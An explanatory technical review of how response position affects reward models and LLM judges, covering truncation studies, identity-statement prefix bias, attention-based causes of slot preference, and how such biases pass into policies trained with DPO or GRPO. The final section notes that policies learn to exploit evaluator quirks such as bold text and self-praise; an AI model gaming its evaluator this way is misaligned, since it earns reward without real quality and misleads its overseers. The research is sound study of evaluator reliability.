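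The final step also deserves special weight in process reward models trained on Monte Carlo labels. Each score estimates the chance of success, and the last estimate is based on the whole solution. Multiplying the scores would count the same information repeatedly. Zhang and colleagues found that using only the last score worked better for these models, while multiplying the scores or taking the lowest worked better for models trained on labels from people or an LLM judge.

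Developers who care only about final answers may still get more accurate ones by checking the steps during training. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base with a verifier that rewarded a right answer only when the derivation was also sound. Compared with rewarding every right answer, this raised the model's accuracy by 8.3 points on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and by 9.1 points on AIME 2025.

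Most long responses outside mathematics can't be judged by a single answer. If a medical review gives the wrong dose in its third paragraph, that paragraph is unsafe to follow even if the closing summary is correct. An evaluator that catches such an error only when it comes near the end will therefore miss errors that matter.

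## Do the opening words of a response decide its score?

The opening words seldom decide the score, although the first half of a response often predicts it. Reward models trained on only the first half of each response do about as well as those trained on whole responses, probably because a response that starts well usually continues well. An opening can still mislead a reward model. In one set of experiments, adding "I am a woman." to the start of a response often changed which response the model preferred.

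### Training on the first half of each response

In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) cut the end off both responses in every preference pair and kept the original labels. They trained scalar reward models with 2 billion parameters on the shortened pairs, then measured the models' accuracy on RewardBench.

| Training data | Whole responses | First 50% | First 40% | First 33% | First 25% |
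|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 75.85% | 75.88% | 76.35% | 70.00% | 69.92% |
| UltraFeedback | 73.91% | 73.27% | 71.94% | 70.18% | 63.55% |
| RLHFlow | 65.96% | 72.16% | 69.71% | 62.44% | 55.62% |
| SHP, written by people | 70.08% | 70.56% | 69.89% | 68.82% | 67.12% |

Models trained on half of each response matched or beat those trained on whole responses on three data sets and fell 0.6 points behind on the fourth, UltraFeedback. Models trained on a quarter of each response did worse on all four.

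The improvements are less general than they appear from the overall scores. On the RLHFlow data, keeping half of each response raised accuracy on RewardBench's reasoning questions from 59.8% to 83.7%, while accuracy in the other three categories changed by less than three points. On the Skywork data, keeping 40% raised reasoning accuracy by 10.6 points but lowered accuracy on ordinary chat by 10.3. Qi and colleagues give one result per setting with no error range, so some of these differences may come from variation between training runs. For example, Skywork accuracy fell by more than six points when the share kept was cut from 40% to 33%, but barely changed when it was cut again to 25%.

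The first half of a response contains much more than its opening words. In a separate test on four qualities that UltraFeedback rates, such as helpfulness and honesty, average accuracy was 88% with either the whole response or the first half, but 70.5% with only the first tenth. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so the first tenth kept a little over half of the improvement over guessing.

Qi and colleagues conclude that the signal is concentrated in the early part of a response, but their experiments show only that the first half is sufficient. If quality were spread evenly through a response, the last half might be sufficient too. Showing concentration would require training matching models on the last 50%, 40% and 25% of each response and finding that they did worse.

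### How much of the effect is length?

Keeping the same percentage of both responses leaves the longer one longer, so a model can still learn to prefer length. Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, removed the length difference by cutting the longer response in each pair to the length of the shorter one. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with DPO and with SimPO, a related method that doesn't compare the model with its starting version. The table shows the trained model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark.

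| Training method | Lengths equalised first? | First 25% | First 50% | First 75% | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | No | 14.1% | 17.2% | 16.2% | 12.9% |
| DPO | Yes | 23.5% | 24.9% | 26.7% | 24.7% |
| SimPO | No | 12.5% | 17.0% | 11.9% | 20.0% |
| SimPO | Yes | 19.9% | 26.1% | 24.5% | 24.2% |

Equalising the lengths nearly doubled the DPO model's win rate. Cutting each response to half its own length helped much less, and it hurt performance with SimPO. These results concern policies, so they are only indirect evidence about reward models, but they suggest that part of truncation's effect comes from changing the lengths.

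### Where DPO changes a model

Qi and colleagues also ran DPO on truncated Skywork data, starting from Llama 3.1 8B. The length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 21.5% before training and 24.9% after training on whole responses. Training on the first half of each response gave 25.2%, and training on the first 40% gave 24.9%. Training on the first quarter gave 21.1%, which was no improvement over the starting model.

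They then looked at where in a response a DPO-trained model differs from its starting model. At each token they computed the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models' predictions,

$$\mathrm{KL} = \sum_v \pi_{\text{DPO}}(v)\,\log\frac{\pi_{\text{DPO}}(v)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(v)},$$

where $v$ runs over the possible next tokens and each $\pi$ is a model's probability for that token given the text so far. The divergence is zero when the models agree exactly. It was high for the first tokens and then fell steeply.

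DPO may still affect the rest of the response. When the two models are compared at the hundredth token, both are continuing the same 99 tokens, which the DPO-trained model chose. The starting model might never have written that opening, but it tends to continue it in the same way. The models also have more room to differ at the start, because Xiao and colleagues measured that models are least certain about their next token there.

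In a second experiment that supports this reading, Qi and colleagues used the DPO-trained model to generate the first tokens and the starting model to generate the rest. At the same total divergence from the starting model, these responses earned more reward than responses in which a blend of the two models generated every token. Much of DPO's benefit therefore seems to come from better opening tokens.

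### Good responses are often good from the start

The opening of a response can predict its score even if the evaluator has no bias towards openings. Knowledgeable writers usually show their knowledge in the first paragraph, and a refusal of a dangerous request usually comes in the first sentence.

The best evidence for this explanation comes from Xiao and colleagues, who defined the quality of an opening as the average reward of the complete responses that a model writes from it:

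$$Q(y_{\le k}) = \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,\; y_{\le k}\oplus y_{>k})\big].$$

Here $y_{\le k}$ is the first $k$ tokens of a response to prompt $x$, $y_{>k}$ is a newly written continuation, and $\oplus$ joins them. The experiment used 1,000 preference pairs from UltraFeedback, with both responses cut at various points. Two models wrote several continuations from each opening, and a reward model scored the resulting responses. Continuations of the preferred response's opening scored higher than those of the rejected response's opening, even when the openings were short. The gap grew as the openings got longer, but more and more slowly.

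A reward model scored each continuation with the original opening still attached, so the gap could also have come from the model overvaluing openings. Human ratings of the continuations alone would settle the question.

Math solutions can be scored without relying on an evaluator's taste because their answers are right or wrong. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) forced a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model to begin its solutions to MATH-500 problems with particular words. After "Okay", the model most often worked through the problem and reached a correct answer, typically in hundreds of tokens or more. After "Answer", it most often guessed and got the problem wrong, in a few dozen tokens at most.

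Choosing among openings also helps in practice. In *Adaptive Blockwise Search*, Quamar, Areeb and colleagues (2025) generated responses one block at a time, sampling several candidates for each block and keeping the one that a reward model scored highest. With the same total number of samples, drawing more candidates for the early blocks worked better than an even split, which worked better than drawing more for the late blocks. This order held on all four data sets, including the school mathematics problems of GSM8K.

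The signal also appears in text written by people. The SHP responses are Reddit comments, with preferences inferred from upvotes, and reward models trained on the first half of each comment again did as well as those trained on whole comments. This result doesn't show whether the comments were good throughout or readers voted after the first few lines.

The explanation fails when quality depends on the ending. Xiao and colleagues warn that truncating responses to equal length may not suit mathematical reasoning, where the final answer can decide which response is better. The method also depends on whether the preference labels still hold after truncation. In one setting, 93.8% of pairs kept their ranking, and the trained model's win rate fell by 2.8 points. In two others, at least 98.5% kept their ranking, and the win rate rose by 2.0 and 2.9 points.

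### What a finished reward model makes of an unfinished response

A reward model trained on openings can learn to use them, but ordinary reward models are trained on complete responses. *From Outcomes to Processes* (Xie, Xu et al., 2025) tested such ordinary models on only the beginnings of responses from HH-RLHF, a set of conversations with human preference labels. The models scored the preferred response's opening higher in 57% of pairs after five tokens and in 60% after 50 tokens, compared with 50% for guessing.

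Reward models have trouble scoring openings partly because an opening often doesn't show which full response is better. Xie and colleagues used GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 as stand-ins for human readers, and even when these models read the first 50 tokens, their preferences matched the label on the full responses less than 65% of the time. Training reward models only on complete responses probably contributes as well.

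Process reward models give more stable early scores. *Accelerating LLM Reasoning via Early Rejection with Partial Reward Modeling* (2025) found that, on mathematics problems, such a model's scores for the first third of a solution predicted its final scores well. Both sets of scores come from the same model, so they could agree and both be wrong.

### Early signals and late detection

The scalar reward model that Huang and colleagues tested was best at catching planted errors near the end of a response. This need not contradict the truncation results, which show which parts of the text are enough to predict the labels when a model is trained on them. Planting errors shows which changes affect the score of a model that has already been trained.

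Both results can be true at once. Suppose a reward model scores a response by adding up the points for its four sentences, counting the last one three times. Every sentence in response A deserves 7 points and every sentence in response B deserves 5, so A wins by 42 to 30. Someone who read only the first sentence of each response would also pick A.

If an error lowers A's first sentence from 7 points to 2, A's total falls by 5 and A still wins, 37 to 30. If the same error is in the last sentence, A's total falls by 15 and A loses, 27 to 30. The model is therefore three times as sensitive to the ending as to the opening, even though the opening predicts the label perfectly.

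In ordinary data, a response that begins well tends to end well, so a model can give most of its weight to either part and still reach the right verdict. Planted errors break this link, which makes it possible to tell which part the model relies on.

Nikulkov gives an example of a score recovering from a poor start. A reward model trained to give meaningful scores at every token evaluated two answers to a question about the capital of Italy. "Rome" got the higher final score. In "It is Rome", the first two words lowered the score, and "Rome" then raised it sharply.

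### Scoring every possible one-word answer

Researchers can test every possible response when responses are very short. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies contained about 128,000 tokens for models built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Gemma.

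The models' rankings differed considerably, even between models from the same developer. One built on Gemma ranked "LOVE" highest, while one built on Llama ranked "freedom" highest. The Gemma model gave its lowest scores mostly to slurs and words for violence, and the Llama model gave its lowest mostly to fragments of code. Both also gave very low scores to some ordinary words for minority groups.

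Common words tended to score higher than rare ones. Some common words are also more positive, but after the researchers adjusted for that, the preference remained statistically significant in two to eight of the ten models, depending on the question.

A follow-up, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), traced some of the differences to the language models underlying the reward models. It compared words about achievement with words about relationships, using 54 versions of the question. Reward models built on Llama ranked achievement words higher than those built on Gemma did, and the original language models differed in the same way before any preference training. The difference also appeared when the researchers trained reward models from Llama and Gemma on identical data.

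Each answer in these experiments was a single word, and the results show that a reward model's score can depend strongly on which word it is. They don't show how much the first word of a longer response matters. An ordinary reward model produces its score at the last token, so a first word followed by 300 others may have much less influence. A direct test would put different first words before the same continuation.

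### Adding an identity statement to the start

Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) ran a test of this kind in *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*. They added short statements such as "I am a woman." and "I am black." to the start of the responses, leaving the user's question and the rest of each response unchanged.

Unlike ordinary reward models, theirs take the question and both responses together as input. The model scores the pair in both orders, and the order with the higher score determines which response wins. A constant preference for one slot therefore cancels out.

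Kumar and colleagues used two measures:

- Auto-influence compares two copies of the same response with different statements in front. An unbiased model would choose each statement half the time, so the measure is the distance of the win rate from 50%.
- Cross-influence puts different statements in front of the better and the worse response. It measures how far accuracy moves from its level with no statements.

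A Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters, trained on answers from Reddit's legal advice forum, scored a response with "I am a woman." higher than an identical response with no such statement 98.8% of the time. It scored the "I am a woman." response higher than the one with "I am a man." 90.5% of the time. The table shows the model's accuracy when the two responses differed in quality.

| Start of better response | Start of worse response | Accuracy |
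|---|---|---|
| No statement | No statement | 79.1% |
| "I am a woman." | No statement | 88.0% |
| No statement | "I am a woman." | 61.1% |
| "I am a woman." | "I am a man." | 84.9% |
| "I am a man." | "I am a woman." | 69.9% |
| "I am a woman." | "I am a woman." | 79.0% |

The statements did not lower the model's accuracy when both responses had the same one. When only the worse response had one, accuracy fell from 29 points above chance to 11.

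The win rates make the effect look larger than it is. The two copies of a response differ only in the added statement, so even a tiny difference in score decides the winner. If a model always scored one statement a thousandth of a point higher, that statement would win 100% of the time. Accuracy is a better measure of the effect's size because it changes only when a statement outweighs a real difference between two responses. Across seven models trained on the legal data, accuracy changed by 4 to 14 points on average with the gender statements and by 2 to 13 points with the racial ones.

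Much of the preference was for any opening statement over none. "I am a man." beat no statement 93% of the time, and each of the three racial statements did so at least 90% of the time. Reddit users may upvote answers from people who introduce themselves, in which case the models could have learned to favour that kind of opening. On Anthropic's preference data, where language models wrote the responses, the trained models instead preferred responses with no statement.

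The training data seems to be the main source of the bias. Before preference training, the underlying language models favoured different groups, but after training on Reddit data, nearly all of them favoured the same ones. Kumar and colleagues placed the statements only at the start, so they measured the effects of wording and position together. The same statements at the end might have had as much effect, or more.

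To reduce the bias, Kumar and colleagues made three copies of each training pair, added randomly chosen statements to the two responses in each copy, and kept the original label, so that the statements carried no information about which response was better. After the Llama 2 model was trained on this data, its accuracy changed much less when the statements differed, and it had almost no preference between the gender statements. Its accuracy on unaltered responses stayed about the same. They plot the reductions but don't give the exact sizes.

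Retraining also reversed the model's preference for having a statement, so that it clearly preferred responses without one, though this had little effect on its accuracy. The protection partly extended to statements the model had not seen in training. A model trained with racial statements became less sensitive to gender statements, but remained more sensitive to them than a model trained with gender statements.

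## Why do evaluators depend on position?

Transformers, the type of network behind nearly all language models, process text in a way that depends on its order, and training does not reliably teach them to ignore that order when it is irrelevant. This explains how position can affect a score, but which position an evaluator favours also depends on the training data and the task. The effect is largest when the evaluator has little other information on which to base its judgement. Experiments support some of these causes, while others are still conjectures.

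### How order enters a transformer

A transformer updates the hidden state of each token layer by layer. In every layer, a step called attention adds a weighted average of information from other tokens. Two features, causal attention and position embeddings, make this step depend on the order of the tokens.

In causal attention, the state at each token depends only on that token and the ones before it. In a judge's prompt reduced to four tokens, "Compare", "P", "Q" and "Winner", where P and Q stand for the two answers, the state at P depends on "Compare" and P, while the state at Q depends on "Compare", P and Q. The model therefore processes only Q with information about the other answer. If the answers are swapped, it processes only P that way.

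Position embeddings add information about where each token stands. The most popular kind, rotary embeddings or RoPE, makes the attention between two tokens depend partly on the distance between them. "Winner", where the judge gives its verdict, is one step from Q and two steps from P, and a swap exchanges those distances. Leaving out a scaling constant, the weight that token $i$ gives to token $j$ is

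$$A_{ij}=\frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k\le i}e^{s_{ik}}},\qquad s_{ij}=q_i\,R_{i-j}\,k_j^{\top}.$$

Here $q_i$ and $k_j$ are vectors computed from the states of tokens $i$ and $j$, and $R_{i-j}$ is a rotation that depends only on the distance between the tokens. The sum stops at $i$ because token $i$ cannot attend to later tokens.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models* that the order of the answers can affect a transformer's verdict only through causal attention or position embeddings, because every other operation treats each token separately and gives the same result wherever the token stands. They also proved that if neither of these two features depends on the order of the answers, the output doesn't either, and they used this result to build a correction.

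The argument holds for any standard transformer, but it does not show which slot a judge will prefer. Wang and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B a question and 20 documents, one of which contained the answer. They compared normal runs with runs in which the documents could not attend to each other. From the differences, they hypothesise that causal attention favours early text and RoPE favours text near the end.

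### Why more layers may favour the first answer

Causal attention gives early text more paths to the verdict. Suppose each token in the four-token example divides its attention equally among itself and the tokens before it. After one layer, the state at "Winner" contains equal parts of all four tokens. The second layer averages states that already include earlier tokens, so the early tokens are counted again. The table shows how much each original token contributes to "Winner".

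| Layers | "Compare" | P | Q | "Winner" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 52% | 27% | 15% | 6% |
| 3 | 72% | 20% | 6% | 2% |

After three layers, the first answer contributes about three times as much as the second.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, proved a general version of this. With causal attention and no position embeddings, the first token's share approaches 100% as the number of layers grows, regardless of the text. The theorem covers a simplified attention-only network, without a real model's feed-forward layers or the residual connections that carry each token's state forward. The first token of a judge's prompt is also usually a marker or part of the instructions, not part of the first answer, so any advantage for that answer must arise before the limit is reached, as it does in the table.

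Position embeddings can pull the other way. If attention within each layer shrinks by a factor of $e^{-m}$ for every token of distance, the text with the most total influence lies about

$$x^*=\frac{t}{e^m-1}$$

tokens back, where $t$ is the number of layers. If attention halves with each token, $e^m=2$, and the peak is about 10 tokens back with 10 layers and 30 tokens back with 30. More layers favour earlier text, and a steeper decline favours later text. RoPE has a similar but much gentler effect.

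Wu and colleagues tested the theory on small networks trained to find which of eight items matched a query. During training, the matching item was equally likely to be in any position. Deeper networks still did better when it came early, and both kinds of position embedding that weaken attention to distant tokens reduced this advantage. Because the training data favoured no position, the result is evidence that architecture causes the advantage, though only in toy networks.

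A second experiment showed that training data also matters. The networks learned from data in which the match always came first or last. Those with RoPE did best when the match was at either end and worst when it was in the middle, a pattern also seen in large language models. Those with causal attention alone learned to favour only the first position.

### Larger and smaller judges

Larger models usually have more layers, so under this theory they should lean more towards the first answer. Wang and colleagues found such a trend in one model family by measuring accuracy on RewardBench with the better answer always first and then always second.

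| Judge | Better answer first | Better answer second | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5 1.8B | 36.3% | 66.2% | −29.9 |
| Qwen1.5 4B | 29.5% | 76.6% | −47.1 |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 61.4% | 59.6% | +1.8 |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 74.2% | 74.8% | −0.6 |
| Qwen1.5 72B | 79.6% | 69.5% | +10.1 |
| Qwen1.5 110B | 87.2% | 75.7% | +11.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 67.5% | 66.3% | +1.2 |
| Llama 3 70B | 78.0% | 76.5% | +1.5 |

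The two smallest Qwen judges strongly favoured the second answer, and the two largest favoured the first. The two Llama judges showed almost no preference on the full benchmark, but on its reasoning questions both favoured the first answer, the smaller judge by 14.3 points and the larger by 7.5.

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), an early study of AI-generated preference labels, found the same trend in Google's PaLM 2 models. The largest model chose the same slot in both orders on 18% of pairs, and 94% of those choices were for the first slot. The two smaller models did so on 21% and 56% of pairs, mostly choosing the second slot.

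Later results don't fit this pattern. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for judges, the small models Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B had the strongest preferences for the first answer. In *PerSo* (2026), models chose between two persuaders shown in random order. Most chose each position about equally often, but DeepSeek-V3.1 and V3.2, both very large, chose the second option at least 60% of the time. Of Seo's two image judges, the smaller favoured the first position and the larger had no overall preference.

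Model size therefore does not predict the direction of the position effect across model families. Even within one family, larger models differ in ability and training as well as depth, so these comparisons do not show that depth causes the trend.

### Reading the score from the last token

A scalar reward model produces its score at the last token. RoPE could therefore favour text near the end of a response, which is closest to that token, while causal attention could favour the beginning. The model's design alone does not determine which effect is stronger.

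Huang and colleagues offer a different explanation for why their scalar model caught planted errors best near the end. Both inputs in a preference pair begin with the same instruction and differ only in the responses that follow, so training may teach the model to concentrate on the later part of its input. They did not test this idea. It could explain why a model attends more to the response than to the prompt, but not why it would weigh the last paragraph of a response more than the first, since the two responses usually differ from their first words onwards.

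The closest test comes from dense retrievers, which turn documents into lists of numbers and match them with search queries. *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In-or Learned from Data?* (2026) fine-tuned the same models on documents with the answer at either the beginning or the end. The table shows the results for Qwen3-0.6B on a ranking measure where higher is better.

| Answers in training | Test answer near the start | Test answer much later |
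|---|---|---|
| At the beginning | 0.672 | 0.407 |
| At the end | 0.415 | 0.702 |

Changing the retrievers' training data reversed their position preference with the same architecture. When the answers in the training data were spread evenly across positions, results varied much less with position. Some of these retrievers also take their representation of the document from its last token, so that design does not force a model to favour the ending. The same experiment on a reward model would train it on preference pairs that differ only early or only late in the response, then test it with planted errors.

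### What a reward model attends to

In *Lost in the Context*, Dou, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a scalar reward model from Llama 3.1 8B on HH-RLHF and measured the attention weights behind its score. Depending on the layer, 60% to 89% of the attention went to two special markers, one at the start of the text and one between the conversation and the response. The response received 6% to 20%, and the whole conversation before it received 5% to 22%.

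These figures are weak evidence for Dou and colleagues' conclusion that the model neglects the conversation. In most layers, the conversation received at least as much attention as the response. The marker between them can also carry information about the conversation, because its state depends on everything before it.

Stronger evidence came from deleting progressively more of the conversation, starting from the beginning. Accuracy was 72.0% with the full conversation, 71.9% with half of it removed and 68.5% with 90% removed. Removing another 7% cut accuracy to 61.8%, a larger drop than the first 90% caused. The model therefore relied mostly on the last part of the conversation.

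Evaluators may have good reason to focus on the end of a conversation, since it usually contains the request that the response should answer. One study located the passages in the training data that were relevant to judging each response and found a high proportion of them near the end. The study suggests that this pattern taught the model to neglect earlier text, but it did not test this by varying the pattern.

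The tests did show that attention affects how useful a reward model is. A reward model trained to attend more to the relevant passages produced better policies. On helpfulness prompts, its policy won 38% of comparisons with a policy from the standard reward model and lost 22%. None of the tests compared the beginning of a response with its end, so they cannot explain why some reward models detect late errors better.

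### Labels that favour one slot

A pairwise judge could learn to prefer one position if the labels in its training data favour that position. Human labels might favour the second position, because a reader who has just finished the second answer may remember it better.

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin et al., 2024) reports one of the few measurements. Three to five people compared each pair of responses, and the researchers combined their ratings. Response 2 won 41.6% of the tasks and Response 1 won 36.5%, with no overall preference in the rest. Most of the gap came from slight preferences. Response 2 was "slightly better" in 18.5% of tasks and Response 1 in 14.8%, while stronger preferences favored Response 2 in 23.1% and Response 1 in 21.7%.

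A weak preference for the second slot would produce that concentration. However, the researchers note that stronger models may have written more of the second responses. Showing the same pairs to new annotators in the opposite order would distinguish between the two explanations.

Response 2 won 53% of the tasks with a clear preference. Even if order caused all of this skew, a judge that copied it would be only slightly biased. The skew could not explain a preference as strong as the one Zhang and colleagues measured in Claude Haiku 4.5.

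Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*, compared people's choices in both orders. Annotators chose their more favoured slot both times on 20% of pairs, compared with 32% for Vicuna. Random choice would give 25% for either slot, so the human figure doesn't clearly show a slot preference.

A judge can also become biased without skewed labels. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) describes an evaluator trained on pairs in random order, which should have removed any link between position and label. When shown each pair in both orders, the evaluator still scored the first reply higher both times on 75.8% of pairs. Its accuracy was 94.9% when the preferred reply always came first and 19.2% when it always came second.

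Scalar reward models never see the slots, so a skew can only make some of their training labels wrong.

### When a judge has little evidence

A fixed preference for one position matters most when the judge detects little difference in quality between the responses. The strongest evidence comes from Feng and colleagues, who found that inconsistent verdicts rose sharply when the responses were closer in quality. First-token tests by Villuri and colleagues also support this.

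Shaik and colleagues found low accuracy on flipped pairs, but this adds little support because even a capable judge's accuracy on such pairs always averages 50% over the two orders.

A judge's hidden states may also contain information that does not affect its verdict. Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, trained probes on the hidden states of 50 open judges to predict which answer people preferred. One of their benchmarks was the adversarial part of LLMBar, where the answer that looks better on the surface is the worse one. The judges' verdicts matched the human labels on this benchmark only 45.6% of the time, even after averaging over both orders. The probes matched the labels 84.6% of the time, or 68.6% after the researchers removed the influence of length and other surface features.

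On JudgeBench, by contrast, the verdicts were right 54.5% of the time and the probes 54.8%, so the probes recovered almost no information that the judges had failed to use. A real lack of evidence therefore probably explains many of the flips that Shaik and colleagues recorded on the same benchmark. That lack determines how often a position preference shows, but it doesn't explain why the preference exists.

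### Attention heads that carry the preference

Each attention layer contains several heads, which compute separate sets of attention weights. Mukherjee and Sitaram looked for heads that carry position bias in 41 judges by disabling heads while each judge was running and measuring the change in its verdicts.

Disabling the heads with the largest effect reduced position bias by 33% to 54%, compared with about 3% for randomly chosen heads. Disabling heads selected on one benchmark also reduced the bias by 51% on others. This is causal evidence that a small group of heads produces part of the bias, although roughly half or more of it usually remained.

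A common shortcut, estimating a component's importance from what it adds directly to the verdict, would have identified different components. Across the 41 judges, its rankings correlated at only 0.31 with rankings based on disabling components. The shortcut misses effects that pass through other parts of the network before reaching the verdict, and these made up 82% of the biased effect.

Disabling an attention head shows that it affects the verdict, but not how that effect arose. The head's position bias could come from the architecture, the pretraining text or later fine-tuning.

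### Why judges favour opposite slots

Causal attention is probably not the only cause, because nearly all of these judges use it and yet they favor different positions, even when they share an architecture. Koo and colleagues tested Alpaca 13B and Vicuna 13B, which are both fine-tuned versions of Llama models. Alpaca chose the second answer in both orders on 82% of pairs and almost never chose the first both times. Vicuna chose the first both times on 32% of pairs and the second on 17%. Their fine-tuning is the most likely source of the difference.

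Training can also change a single judge's position preference. *Writing-Zero* (2025) describes a judge that favoured the second answer after its initial fine-tuning. During reinforcement learning, its choices moved towards an even split between the two positions, with no change in architecture.

Training cannot be the whole explanation either, because the same trained judge can behave differently across tasks, as Llama 4 Scout did between chat questions and software design. Position preference can also vary with the criterion. In *PRIMEAPE*, the judges' average preference for the first answer was 0.20 when they assessed relevance and 0.06 when they assessed naturalness, on a scale where 0 means no preference.

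The evidence fits a combination of causes. Causal attention and position embeddings let the judge detect the order of the responses, and training determines how its attention heads respond to that order. The task and prompt affect how strongly those heads act, and the difference in quality between the responses determines whether they change the verdict. Nobody has yet traced a preference for one position through all these stages in a single judge. A researcher could do so by fine-tuning one copy of a model on labels skewed towards the first response and another on labels skewed towards the second, then disabling heads in each copy to see whether the same ones produce both preferences.

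## How do position effects reach a model trained on the evaluator's scores?

Position effects reach a policy through wrong preference labels and through scores that favor some of its responses over others because of position. If the effect depends on the order in which the evaluator sees the responses, randomizing that order turns most of it into noise. But the policy can learn to exploit an effect that depends on where content appears within a response. Researchers have shown that policies learn to produce the bold text, particular words and self-praise that an evaluator rewards, but there is almost no comparable evidence for position.

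### Slot effects in preference labels

Suppose an LLM judge labels pairs for a reward model or for DPO. On a share $f$ of the pairs, its slot preference decides the verdict. On the rest, it picks the better response with accuracy $a$. If the order is random, the favoured slot holds the better response half the time, so the share of correct labels is

$$(1-f)\,a+\frac{f}{2}.$$

With $f=0.3$ and $a=0.8$, 71% of the labels are right.

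These extra errors do not favour any kind of response. If the better response would win 80% of fair labels, a Bradley-Terry reward model learns a score gap of 1.39. If the errors lower that share to 71%, the gap shrinks to 0.90, but the better response still scores higher. The main effect is that the reward model needs roughly twice as many labels to identify the better response with the same confidence, because the margin over guessing falls from 30 percentage points to 21.

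The errors fall mostly on close pairs, though, because that is where slot preference tends to decide the verdict, so $f$ may be near zero for easy comparisons and very high for hard ones. The reward model's training labels are then least accurate for fine distinctions, which it later needs to make when ranking several samples from the same policy.

A fixed order does more damage. Suppose a developer compares models A and B, always puts A's response first, and uses a judge that favours the first slot. With $f=0.3$ and two equally good models, A wins 65% of the labels. Even if A's response were better only 40% of the time, A would win 58% of the labels.

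A scalar reward model trained on these labels isn't given the slots, but it learns to reward whatever else distinguishes A's responses, such as their length, layout or frequent phrases. The policy then learns to produce those features. Shuffling the candidates later will not remove the slot effect, because it has become a preference about content.

Randomising the order during labelling prevents this, and *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) does so when collecting rewards for the policy. Labels built from separate scores carry a similar risk. Xu and colleagues found that rubric order often changed which response ranked first.

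### How an early RLAIF study handled order

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* measured its labellers' position bias and corrected for it. A PaLM 2 model compared each pair of responses in both orders, expressing its preference as probabilities for the tokens "1" and "2", and the researchers averaged the two results. The reward model then learned from these averages, such as 60% to 40%, rather than just from which response won.

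In the slot-preference model, averaging over both orders removes the direction of a strong slot preference but doesn't recover the information lost to it. In the earlier example, with a quality gap of $d=1$ and a slot preference of $b=0.5$, the better response's 82% and 62% average to 72%, very close to the 73% that an unbiased judge would give. With $b=3$, the two figures are 98% and 12%, and the average is 55%. The averaged label still favors the better response, but it is much less informative about how much better that response is.

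The smallest labeller, which had by far the highest flip rate, agreed with human preferences 62.7% of the time, compared with 78.0% for the largest. Smaller models are also less capable in general, so position explains only part of that gap.

Even so, the smallest labeller was good enough to train a useful policy. On summarisation, people preferred this policy's output to that of a supervised fine-tuned model in 68% of comparisons, compared with 71% for the policy trained with the largest labeller. The difference was not statistically significant. It is unclear how much of this success was due to averaging, because the researchers did not train a policy on labels from a single order.

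The researchers trained two policies that differed only in how well the AI labels agreed with people, and the policy with the better labels had a significantly higher win rate. They acknowledge that two policies are weak evidence for a general rule, but the result supports the assumption that label errors affect the policy.

In another variant, the smallest model scored each response on its own from 1 to 10 while the policy was training, so there was no response order to affect the scores. People preferred the resulting policy to the one trained on the same model's pairwise labels 60% of the time. The researchers credit the lack of a separate reward model, which goes out of date as the policy changes. Scoring responses separately may have helped too, but the comparison can't isolate its effect because both things changed at once.

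### A constant bonus cancels and a varying one does not

In online training, the policy keeps writing new responses and the evaluator keeps scoring them. A common algorithm for this is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several responses to one prompt and converts each reward $R_i$ into an advantage:

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\operatorname{mean}(R)}{\operatorname{std}(R)}.$$

Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. If a position effect adds the same constant to every reward, the mean reward rises by that constant and the standard deviation does not change, so every advantage stays the same. A rubric order that raises the judge's scores for all responses by the same amount therefore does not change what the policy learns.

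The table shows four responses under fair scoring, with 0.3 added to every reward, and with 0.3 added only to the third.

| Response | Fair reward | Advantage | Advantage, all +0.3 | Advantage, only third +0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 1.43 | 1.43 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 0.3 | −0.65 | −0.65 | −0.78 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 1.18 |
| 4 | 0.2 | −1.17 | −1.17 | −1.18 |

When only the third response gets the bonus, its advantage triples and the best response loses almost half of its own.

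Dividing by the standard deviation makes this worse when the responses are about equally good. If four responses should all score 0.50 but one of them gets 0.52 because of its position, its advantage is 1.73. A position bonus of 0.20 instead of 0.02 would give the same advantage, because nothing else in the group varies.

*OPD Before RL* (2026), which trains policies against rubrics, describes a run in which all eight responses to a prompt received full marks in 41.2% of groups at one stage. The rubric score gives the policy no direction in such a group. If a judge marked down one response because of its arrangement, that deduction would be the group's only rubric signal.

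The bonus also cancels only when it is part of a numerical score. Suppose a deterministic judge outputs only a win or a loss, and it compares four of the policy's responses with the same reference response, always placing the policy's response first. If their quality gaps to the reference are 1, 0.2, −0.2 and −1, an unbiased judge would give two wins and two losses. A judge with a first-slot preference of 0.5 gives three wins, so a response slightly worse than the reference gets the same reward as the best one.

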